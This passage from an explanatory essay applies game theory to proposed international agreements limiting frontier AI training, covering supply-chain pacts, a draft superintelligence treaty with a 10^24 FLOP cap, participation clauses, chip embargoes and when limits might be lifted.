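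Members of a climate club cut their own emissions and penalise outsiders, whereas members of a supply-chain pact at most penalise outsiders. The pact excludes China, and members may lose sales there as trade is restricted, but it does not limit the AI that their own companies train. By securing chips and minerals for one another, members probably help those companies train more.

It could still matter for a later agreement, because it gives the states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment practice in acting together. But its incentives currently work against such an agreement. A penalty on outsiders persuades them to join only if they can escape it by accepting the members' obligations. If China can't join on any terms, it has no reason to change its AI policy and a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave a future coalition with less to withhold.

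### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is at the opposite extreme. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, move chips into monitored facilities, and stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use today's AI systems.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join in stages or lose access to AI chips. Under the draft, a state's attempt to build superintelligence would count as a threat to everyone's security, and members could act in self-defence, with force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that progress in AI could make its limits less effective.

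The current American government objects to any international limit on AI, rather than to the draft's particular design. Kratsios has described international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

It is harder to say how the design could grow from two members to many without becoming weaker. Each of the three obvious methods works better for some states than for others.

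#### Minimum participation

An agreement could be written to take effect only once every state capable of building superintelligence has ratified it. In the pollution game, such a clause would not deter a state from staying out, because the others would rather continue without it than abandon the agreement. The clause becomes credible when one outsider can undo everyone's restraint. In the earlier five-state example, if one state refused, the other four would lose 4 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would stop. The clause also protects early signatories, who give up nothing until the last state has joined.

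But the last state to sign gains a strong bargaining position. Its signature is worth 11 to each of the other four, so it could demand up to 44 in total. If it demanded an exemption from the limits, the agreement would protect nobody. Outsiders are probably a couple of years behind, so the United States and China could also gain by starting without them. That possibility makes the clause less credible, though it also reduces the last signatory's bargaining power. The draft's staged entry suits this situation better than waiting for everybody, provided the leading states use the time to bring the others in.

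#### Different obligations

A single cap on training would be deeper for some members than for others. It would require a great deal of the United States and China and nothing of a country that has never trained a large model. Most countries could therefore join without weakening the terms.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew in a similar way. About 190 states belong to it, but most had not planned to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted them, never joined. Counting members would also exaggerate the breadth of an AI agreement, because its breadth depends on the few states that could reach the frontier. The cap is deep for those states.

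The cap also becomes deeper for the other states over time. As chips get cheaper, more governments and companies can afford to exceed it, so complying means giving up something they could otherwise do. The founders therefore have a reason to bring such states in early, while they would still give up little by joining.

#### Chips for members

Reserved chips work best on a state that wants to train large models but can't make its own hardware. Let *S* be the value to it of the AI uses that the agreement permits, and *F* the extra value of the training that it forbids. As a member it gets *S*. Outside, if an embargo blocks a share *e* of what it could otherwise do with AI, it gets (1 − *e*)(*S* + *F*). It prefers to join when

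*e* ≥ *F*/(*S* + *F*)

If a state values the forbidden training half as much as the permitted uses, an embargo that blocks a third of its chips is enough to deter it. If it values the training four times as much as the permitted uses, the embargo has to block 80 percent. Chips are smuggled into China on a large scale, so blocking 80 percent looks difficult against any determined state with a long coastline or helpful neighbours.

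The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan need to join before the embargo can pressure other countries, and the founders would probably have to compensate them for their suppliers' lost sales.

### Finke's coalition and the end of the limits

Finke avoids part of the problem by assuming a larger group from the start: China and the NATO states, or 33 countries if all of NATO takes part. The group would include Britain and France, which are among the more likely homes of a third frontier developer, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. It would leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so it would control the machines that print advanced chips but not most of the factories that use them. Because the NATO members are allies, it also looks more like an agreement between two sides than one among 33 states. If the allies act as a bloc, punishing a violation involves only two parties, as in a two-power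 agreement. If they don't, each ally may prefer to leave punishment to the United States.

Finke's paper also covers when states should lift the limits, which most of the environmental models can leave out. Nobody expects a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals to end, but many supporters of an AI pause want development to resume once it is safe.

A fixed end date, as in Plan A, weakens an agreement before that date arrives, as any foreseeable end does. If the agreement instead ends when a condition is met, such as proof that researchers can control more capable systems, the end date is uncertain. For a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 that sees a 10 percent chance each year of the condition being met, the effective discount factor (δ) is 0.81, which is still enough for full depth between two equal countries.

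Countries would find it hard to agree on whether the condition has been met. A country that expects to win a resumed race will want to accept weaker evidence of safety than one that expects to lose. Even if both must consent to lifting the limits, either can leave the agreement, so the limits last only as long as the less patient country prefers them to a race. An independent panel could judge the evidence and give each side some assurance that the other was not inventing an excuse, but it could not force either to keep to the limits.

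A compute cap can weaken even if nobody lifts it because, as Finke points out, it only slows progress. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute as the draft's cap allows. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a developer could match that model within the cap after about 15 months. Members would then have to keep lowering the cap or enforce the ban on research, which is much harder to verify. If they did neither, the agreement would gradually lose its depth, even with the same members and rules.
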